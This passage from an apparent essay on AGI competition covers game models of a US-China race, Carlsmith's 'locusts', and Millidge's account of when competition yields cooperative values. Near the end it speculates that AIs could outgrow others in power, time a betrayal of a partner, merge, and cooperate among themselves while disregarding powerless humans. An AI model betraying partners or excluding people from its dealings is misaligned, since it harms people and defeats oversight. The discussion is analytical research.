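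Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a race to AGI. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but when they play only once, the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Having only two players is therefore not enough to sustain cooperation. Each must also be able to punish the other later, and AGI could remove that ability. If a government believed that a short lead would settle the contest for good, the threat of later punishment would do little to deter it, and its δ in the repeated game above would fall below one half.

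Patell's result refutes the claim that competition between states must erode welfare, but it is doubtful that MacInnes ever claimed this, since the conclusion Schaeffer recorded was about what can happen under sufficiently competitive conditions. A good equilibrium may exist alongside a bad one. In the repeated game, if both governments always squeeze, neither gains by stopping alone, so two states that start out squeezing could keep doing so. The world has many more than two states, though Root's choice of players suggests that the contest over AGI might be close to a two-player game. An agreement between governments protects people only from what foreign pressure would make their own government do.

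### Coordination and its limits

Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of harmful competition, which helps to show when Patell's answer would work. In negative-sum competition, such as an arms race, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. All the parties would prefer a way out, so they have a reason to coordinate, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that they often will. The second kind is harder to resolve because it involves competitors who don't want what competition destroys. His example is "locusts", agents that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, so there is nothing to offer them in exchange for slowing down.

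Two governments that care about their people are in an arms race of the first sort, and Patell's equilibrium could hold between them. A government that cares only about power is closer to a locust. It puts no value on its people's welfare, so the payoff of 3 in the repeated game is too high for it, and mutual restraint may be worth no more to it than mutual squeezing. It might still hold back if squeezing were expensive or led to unrest, but AGI could reduce both the expense and the unrest.

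Carlsmith's answer to the harder case is to prevent or limit the competition itself, for instance by stopping such agents from arising or growing too powerful. He finds this frightening as well, because the control required could lead to totalitarian rule or stagnation. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three things that could in principle stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders. A defensive advantage would avoid the dangers of central control, but it would have to last as offensive technology improved.

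### Could competition favour good values?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, questioned the pessimism about competition more generally at the second workshop, in December 2025. In the talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge starts by observing that human values are a product of harsh competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection and friendship, along with anger at people who cheat. Millidge explains liberalism and democracy similarly, as social technologies that let large groups work together without constant fighting.

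Competition also need not end with a single winner. When one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Millidge compares this to coalitions that form against anyone who is taking over. An extractive form of state with 73 per cent of the world's power might likewise face a growing alliance instead of continuing towards 100.

In Millidge's account, though, cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. The agents must have roughly equal power, gain from dealing with one another, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and be able to communicate. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing. Several of these conditions might not hold for AIs. Some AIs could become far more powerful than others, and some might be able to work out the best moment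 to betray a partner. AIs could also merge instead of trading. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the talk doubted that competition after AGI would favour affection or democracy most, partly because AIs can copy themselves and merge.

The condition of equal power is the most troublesome one for MacInnes's question. Millidge asked whether a world of competing AIs would develop values we would recognise, and it might do so without including people in the cooperation. States and AIs could have strong reasons to keep their promises to one another but no reason to keep promises to citizens who can neither help nor harm them. In considering whether competition rewards kindness, Carlsmith similarly objected that people are not reliably nice to the weak.
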